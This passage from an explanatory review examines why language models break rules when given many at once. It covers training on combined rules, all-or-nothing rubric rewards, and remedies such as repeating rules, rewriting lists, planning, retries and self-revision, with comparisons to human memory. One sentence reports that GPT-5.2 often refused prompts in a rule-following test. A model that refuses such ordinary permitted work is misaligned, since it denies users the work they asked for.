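| Qwen2.5 7B, RECAST and reinforcement learning | 16.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% |

Training on long lists didn't help with five rules but improved results with ten or more, which is roughly what the training-distribution account predicts. But the individual differences are small. The scores mostly come in steps of half a point, which suggests only about 200 prompts at each length. Guo and colleagues also drew the test prompts from RECAST-30K itself, which favours the models trained on it. On FollowBench, a separate test with up to five rules, the full training raised both models' all-rules rates by about six points compared with the original data.

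Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by limiting training examples to at most 5, 10 or 15 rules each. Performance was related to how closely the limit matched the number of rules in the test. If longer lists helped only by giving more practice with each rule, the models with the highest limit should have done best on every list. The result also suggests that practice with up to five rules doesn't fully prepare a model for fifteen. A model trained on the complete set of examples did reasonably well on lists of every length.

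Long lists of rules don't help if the answers are poor. When the researchers added rules to the instructions but kept the original answers, Llama's average score (which also includes partial measures) was 18.3%, compared with 27.0% for the original data and 30.5% for the complete method.

Even the improved answers were probably flawed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two of the four models that wrote them, followed all 15 rules in only 6% and 7.5% of their test responses. Choosing the best of four answers would help, but most of the training answers to long lists of rules must still have broken at least one. The trained models' low scores may therefore be due as much to flawed examples as to limits on what such models can learn.

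### Rewarding only complete success

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on prompts with many requirements. Each prompt comes with a rubric listing the criteria a good answer must meet. A judge model checks each criterion, and the model being trained gets a reward of 1 if its answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The researchers also built a test of 1,645 conversations, whose expert-written rubrics average 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the category.

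With this training, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed all the rules 58.1% of the time, up from 51.4%. It also improved from 37.4% to 40.3% on another test of long conversations, but barely changed on IFEval, where it already scored about 90%.

The model could have improved this much by getting slightly better at following each rule, without learning anything about combining them. On the single-turn prompts, which have 7.4 rules on average, the rate of following every rule rose from 60.7% to 66.4%. If errors on different rules are independent, raising the success rate on each rule from 93.5% to 94.6% would be enough to produce that gain. Showing that practice with combinations caused it would have required training another model on the same rules a few at a time.

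The researchers compared different rewards. When the model received credit for the share of criteria it met, its average score was only 53.6%. They suggest that the stricter reward encourages a model to meet every criterion instead of settling for most of them.

Some of the scores are puzzling, though. With partial credit, the single-turn score was 49.8%, well below the untrained model's, while the score for instructions carried over from earlier turns was 64.4%, well above the result with the strict reward. These two figures would fit the rest of the table much better if they were swapped. The paper also gives an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three scores it lists average 52.8%. Guo and colleagues used partial credit and still got gains on their longest lists, so the advantage of the strict reward is uncertain.

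### If a model knows every rule, what is left to learn?

Models also fail on long lists of rules that they follow easily one at a time. Vasileva sorted lists into easy, medium and hard, and found that success on all three had fallen to the same low level by the time a list had five or six rules. More training may seem pointless if a model has already learned each rule.

The Skill-Mix results are good evidence on this question, because Llama 2 got better at combining skills when it practiced combining them, but barely improved when it practiced them one at a time. Similarly, a writer who knows each rule for the thank-you note still has to work out how to follow them all in three sentences.

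This reply works less well for separable rules. In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, a model has nothing to learn about how the rules fit together, yet GPT-4o mini still got worse as the list grew. The training-distribution account can explain this only if long lists are unfamiliar to the model. For example, it might have often replaced one word with another but had little practice at finding the right rule among a hundred.

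Some evidence suggests that the length of a list matters more than the particular rules on it. Kutomanov reports that Harada and colleagues could predict how often a model follows every rule to within about 10% from the number of rules alone, including for combinations not used to fit the prediction. If success depended mainly on having seen a particular combination in training, results should vary much more among lists of the same length. Lack of practice with long lists in general would fit this finding, but so would a capacity limit or diluted attention.

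### Do gains between generations come from training?

Newer models follow many more rules than those of a year or two ago, as the repeat of the required-words test showed. Vasileva's test shows large gains over even shorter periods. Averaged across all list lengths, the all-rules rate rose from 19% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 64% for GPT-5.5, and from 17% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 32% for Opus 4.6 and 50% for Opus 4.7.

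These gains would be hard to explain if all transformers had the same fixed limit. But companies often change a model's size, its training and its use of reasoning at the same time, so we need comparisons that separate their effects.

Size alone seems to make little difference in Vasileva's test. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, a model from the same generation, but it followed all the rules only slightly more often (12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6%).

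The AdvancedIF scores help isolate the effect of reasoning because He and colleagues tested several models with both normal and minimal reasoning. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60.9% to 68.4%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.5% with minimal reasoning, so moving to the newer model made more difference than reasoning did. Normal reasoning added only 0.2 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score.

Better training therefore probably caused much of the improvement, although Google doesn't disclose the size of either Gemini model. But the models may have improved for reasons other than practice at combining rules. For example, GPT-5.2 often refused in Vasileva's test, so training it to refuse less could raise its score considerably without teaching it anything about combining rules.

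### From 7 digits to 79

An experiment on human memory shows that practice can improve a skill greatly, but that its effects can be narrow. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student, S.F., who practised repeating random digits for about an hour a day, several days a week, for more than a year and a half. The experimenter read out one digit per second, and made the next sequence longer after a correct answer and shorter after a mistake. S.F. could repeat about 7 digits at the start and 79 by the end.

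S.F., a keen runner, learned to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes and 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. He later used ages and dates for groups that didn't work as times, and combined the groups into larger ones. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, his span dropped back to about six. He had apparently learned a method for digits without increasing the number of chunks he could hold.

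Training a model on more combinations could work in the same way. The model might learn efficient methods for the kinds of rule it practises, such as planning sentence lengths in advance, while keeping whatever capacity limit it had before. A large improvement after training is therefore weak evidence against such a limit, because it shows only that the model hadn't been making the best use of its capacity.

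Llama 2's training transferred more widely than S.F.'s practice. After learning to combine literary skills, the model was also better at combining logical ones, somewhat as if practice with digits had helped S.F. remember more letters. But it had already been trained on each logical skill separately, and all the tests required the same kind of short text. The rules in IFBench differ more from those in training, and Tülu's score on them after training was still less than half its score on the familiar rules of IFEval.

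## Which remedies work, and which explanation do they support?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt or ask for another attempt. The three explanations predict different results for some of these remedies, so trying the remedies also helps to test the explanations. The table gives the simplest version of each prediction.

| Remedy | Limited capacity | Poorly allocated attention | Too little training on combinations |
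|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rules | Little help, because there are as many rules as before | Helps, by giving weak rules more influence | Little help, because the combination is still unfamiliar |
| Reorder the rules | Helps only if it makes grouping easier | Helps rules that move to better places | Helps if the new order is more familiar |
| Plan first | Helps if the plan divides the work into small steps | Helps, by restating the rules near the answer | Helps if the model has practised planning |
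| Check afterwards | Helps if the model checks one rule at a time | Helps, by drawing attention to neglected rules | Helps if checking is more familiar than writing |
| Try again | Little help, because the limit stays the same | Helps if different rules lose out each time | Little help, because the gap in training stays the same |
| Work in stages | Helps a lot with separable rules, less with interacting ones | Helps, because fewer rules compete at once | Helps, because each stage resembles a short list |

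Checking and working in stages could help under all three accounts, so their success doesn't show which account is right. Repetition and retries are more informative.

### Repeating the rules

Repeating the rules produced the largest gain in *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the test of conversations about images. When the researchers repeated all the rules at the end of the input, the per-rule rate rose from 47% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 86% for GPT-4o, and from 77% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report an average gain of 22.3 points. The models also became more consistent. The share of turns on which all four responses followed every rule rose from 16% to 43%.

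Repeating the rules improved compliance without changing how many there were, so a fixed limit on that number can't explain the gain. Insufficient attention to the rules can explain it, and experiments that boosted attention directly also support this explanation. But the repetition also gathered scattered rules in one place, so it would probably help less when the rules are already listed together.

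Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested a reminder within single prompts. Each prompt contained a writing task with one formatting rule and a second task, such as a sum or a news article to summarise. With ordinary prompts, three models followed the rule 67% to 88% of the time. When the prompt put the rule under the heading "important formatting instruction" and ended by telling the model to remember it, they followed it 90% to 100% of the time.

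However, the version with the reminder also dropped the writing task. In one failure on an ordinary prompt, o4-mini had to end its response with "Peace!" but wrote a rap song that ended that way and then added the summary of the article below it. Mittal sorted 187 failures into types, and 169 belong to types that mostly arise when a response has two parts. Removing one part would prevent many of these failures without any reminder.

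A separate experiment with one to five rules is a fairer test, because the prompts differed only in whether they ended with a reminder. The reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Each figure compares about 120 prompts with the reminder to about 120 without it, so even the largest gain amounts to only about seven prompts. With five rules, the reminder raised DeepSeek's rate by 10 points when the prompt contained no arithmetic problems, lowered it by 30 with one problem and raised it by 30 with three. These swings are probably mostly noise, because each group had only ten prompts.

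The reminder didn't restate any of the rules, which may be why it helped so much less than the repetition in MMMT-IF. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each rule.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested a simpler method, giving the model the whole prompt twice. A model processes each rule using only the text before it, so the second copy lets it process every rule in light of all the others. Without reasoning, models did better with the repeated prompt in 47 of 70 tests and worse in none. With reasoning, the effect was neutral to slightly positive, perhaps because reasoning models often repeat parts of the request themselves. The tests measured accuracy on general benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about long lists of rules.

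### Reordering and rewriting the list

Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite lists of 8 to 20 rules before giving them to a model. Claude grouped the rules by type, with reasoning first and format last, merged any that overlapped, and set priorities between any that conflicted. It also added a final instruction to verify every rule. A developer needs to rewrite each list only once, so this adds no further model calls when people use the prompt.

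Across all list lengths, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's per-rule rate by 11.0 points (95% interval 7.9 to 14.5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3 points (1.2 to 5.5). It made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, whose rate changed by −1.2 points (−4.7 to +2.2). The researchers also tested two controls, one that made the original prompt longer and one that only put the rules in the new order. The table shows the per-rule rates with 20 rules.

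| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Original with padding | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Reordered only | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

Reordering barely affected the two weaker models but lowered Claude's score by nearly 13 points. Other orders, such as putting the hardest rules first, might still help. But no single order is likely to suit every model, since Purpura and colleagues found opposite biases in different models.

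The controls show that GPT-5-mini's gain didn't come from a longer prompt or a new order, but not which other part of the rewrite helped. The closing instruction to verify every rule might have been enough. The notes about priority could also matter a great deal, because these lists include incompatible rules, and a model that gives up JSON can follow many more of the others. Some of the gain may therefore come from better choices about which rules to break, which would be little evidence for or against explanations based on capacity, attention or training.

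Anand and Chattaraj suggest that strong models already work out how the rules fit together, so only weaker ones need this written down. They tested this on nine models from three companies, again with 20 rules. Claude Haiku gained 9 points and Claude Opus lost 2, while GPT-5-mini gained about 12 and GPT-5.5 gained 4. The correlation between a model's original rate and its gain was −0.85, which probably exaggerates the pattern. The gain is the new rate minus the original, so a model that did badly on the original prompts by chance would also appear to gain more. The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, gained only 6 points.

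Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two-thirds of the rules on the longest lists. The researchers had predicted that the rewrite would recover at least half of what each model lost as rules accumulated, but it recovered less than half for every model.

### Planning before writing

Vasileva tested planning, checking and retries on three models each. For planning, an added instruction told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a plan before the response. A control group of prompts had the same token allowance but no such instruction. The average per-rule rates for k rules were close to

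without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948ᵏ⁻¹

with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952ᵏ⁻¹

Both formulas give 64% at eight rules. The number of rules at which models followed every rule less than half the time didn't change consistently, and it got worse for the strongest model. Claude and GPT-5.5 always wrote the plan, so they weren't simply ignoring the instruction to write one, but DeepSeek wrote one only 56% of the time.

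Planning may have made no difference because some of these models already plan. In one of Vasileva's examples, the only rule was to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 understood the rule and had a plan, but made mistakes in carrying it out. It drafted sentences, counted the words, noticed errors and revised, but its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three pairs that should have matched were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded by copying its first three sentences in reverse order.

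Models that don't already reason may have more to gain. Zhao and colleagues tested older models, some of which reason before answering. With their method, the models broke 39% fewer rules than with ordinary prompting and 27.7% fewer than when asked to reason step by step. These figures imply that step-by-step reasoning alone reduced broken rules by about 16%.

One method looks for rules that interfere with each other, then adds a "bridge" instruction that suggests a way to satisfy both. If a model has trouble being comprehensive within 200 words, the bridge might tell it to use sections with bullet points for the key details. The added instruction makes the list longer, yet the model breaks fewer rules, which is hard to explain if only the number of rules matters. The bridge shows the model how to combine two rules, much as training on combinations might. However, finding the interference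 takes many extra responses.

### More room to answer

Increasing the output allowance helped more than planning did. DeepSeek V4 Pro received more tokens in the control group for planning than in Vasileva's main test, but no new instructions. Its all-rules rate first fell below half at five rules instead of three. Each added rule reduced its per-rule rate to 88% of the previous value, compared with 73% in the main test, so at five rules it kept about 59% of its one-rule performance instead of 28%. Claude Opus 4.7 also did much better with a larger allowance.

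Claude's limit rose from three rules to five when it was allowed more tokens, so the limit depends on both the model and the test. Vasileva says that the extra tokens didn't change Claude's capacity. That may be true, but if so, the threshold in the main test didn't measure capacity.

A fixed limit could still exist within each step. Some of DeepSeek's improvement probably came from finishing its answers, since 27% of its responses in the main test lacked the markers around the final text. The rest may have come from extra reasoning, which lets a model handle a few rules at a time, as people do with pen and paper. But on the REL number puzzles, quadrupling the token allowance raised accuracy by only a few points.

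### Trying again

If a model follows every rule with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a single attempt succeeds one-third of the time, at least one of five independent attempts should succeed 87% of the time, a gain of 53 points. Vasileva gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt. At the list lengths where retries helped most, the models gained 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths of the 51 to 54 expected if attempts were independent. Retries moved the threshold by one or two rules.

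Almost all of the five responses had different text, but the models tended to fail the same prompts each time. Suppose a model always succeeds on a fifth of the prompts, never succeeds on two-fifths, and has a one-in-three chance on the rest. Its average on one attempt is still 33%, but five attempts raise it to only 55%, a gain of about 21 points, because retries help only with the last group.

This is good evidence against the idea that models fail mainly through random lapses, but it doesn't distinguish well between the other explanations. A prompt could fail every time because it exceeds the model's capacity, because training never covered anything like it, because the rules are hard to combine, or because it consistently draws the model's attention to the wrong place.

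The result is also compatible with Vasileva's claim that failures within a response are nearly independent. Even if the model gets the sentence count wrong on every attempt, that error may be only weakly related to whether it also uses a forbidden word.

The score for five attempts also assumes that a perfect checker picks out any response that follows every rule. Elder and colleagues measured how much the checker matters by having models write a draft and then five revisions, with up to ten rules. For Llama 3.3 70B with ten rules, the share of rules followed rose from 66% to 70% when a judge model chose the best revision, and to 75% when a verifier chose it. The judge was right about individual rules only 73% of the time.

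### Checking and revising in stages

When Vasileva asked models to check and revise their own responses, the share of responses that followed every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7. Vasileva attributes DeepSeek's larger gain to its lower reliability, which left more errors to fix. But the second pass also gave DeepSeek another chance to finish its answers, and it had already done much better with a higher output limit.

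Elder and colleagues found that choosing the best of five revisions worked better than choosing the best of five new responses, so a draft is a useful starting point. They also tested a method in which a judge lists the broken rules, the model writes a separate revision to fix each one, and the revisions are then merged. This took much more computation than a single repair and improved the result only slightly.

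Fixing one rule violation at a time should avoid a capacity limit, but merging the revisions brings all the rules back together. If one revision shortens a response to 50 words and another adds a missing paragraph, the merged text may break the word limit again. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that fixing one violation often causes another. If the rules were separable, a model could make each repair and leave the rest alone. The judge's errors could also explain the small gain, since a model can't fix a violation that the judge missed.

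More detailed feedback has limited benefits, and knowing which rule is broken is not always enough to fix it. Elder and colleagues found that explaining why each rule was broken made the repairs slightly worse. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o mini revised graphs to meet a set of requirements over three rounds. Telling it only whether each draft passed or failed produced 75% of the total gain in quality. Naming the broken requirements and giving the expected values added the remaining 25%. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models sometimes kept a wrong answer despite specific criticism from a critic with access to the right one.

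### Remedies for people

People can do well with written rules and plenty of time. The annotators who wrote reference answers for Epstein and colleagues followed 94% of the rules at each turn, and took about ten minutes to revise an answer to follow them all. The models followed 47% to 77%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the annotators once the rules were repeated at the end. Neither this study nor the light-bulb puzzles were a controlled test of written lists, because nobody had to do the same work from memory.

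A written list should help most when people forget the rules, as children do with long spoken commands. It might not help much in letter monitoring, where people can still recite the rule they ignore. They need something that makes them think of the rule when the sign appears, like the reminders that helped some people in the Stroop task.

Grouping works if it changes which rules people have to use together. In Bhandari and Duncan's experiments, moving the extra rules to a different sub-task helped, but changing the order of the instructions made no clear difference. Reordering alone didn't help language models in Anand and Chattaraj's test either, but the resemblance may be superficial, because people had to remember the rules, while the list stayed in the models' context throughout.

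Doing steps in sequence helps people for a clearer reason. A young child can build a tower by following two instructions in turn, without having to combine them. A language model that writes out intermediate sums to find a matching triple also replaces one hard step with several easy ones. The parallel is real because in both cases each step involves relating fewer things at once, but this doesn't mean that the same mechanism sets the limit.

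Mittal compares the models' failures with lapses in prospective memory, which is the ability to remember to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People forget such intentions more often when they are busy and less often when there is an obvious cue, and the models' trouble with rules about the end of a response looks similar. But a busy person may stop thinking about the letter altogether, whereas the model's instruction is still in the prompt. Mittal calls the resemblance a "functional analog", and the experiments support only a resemblance in behaviour.
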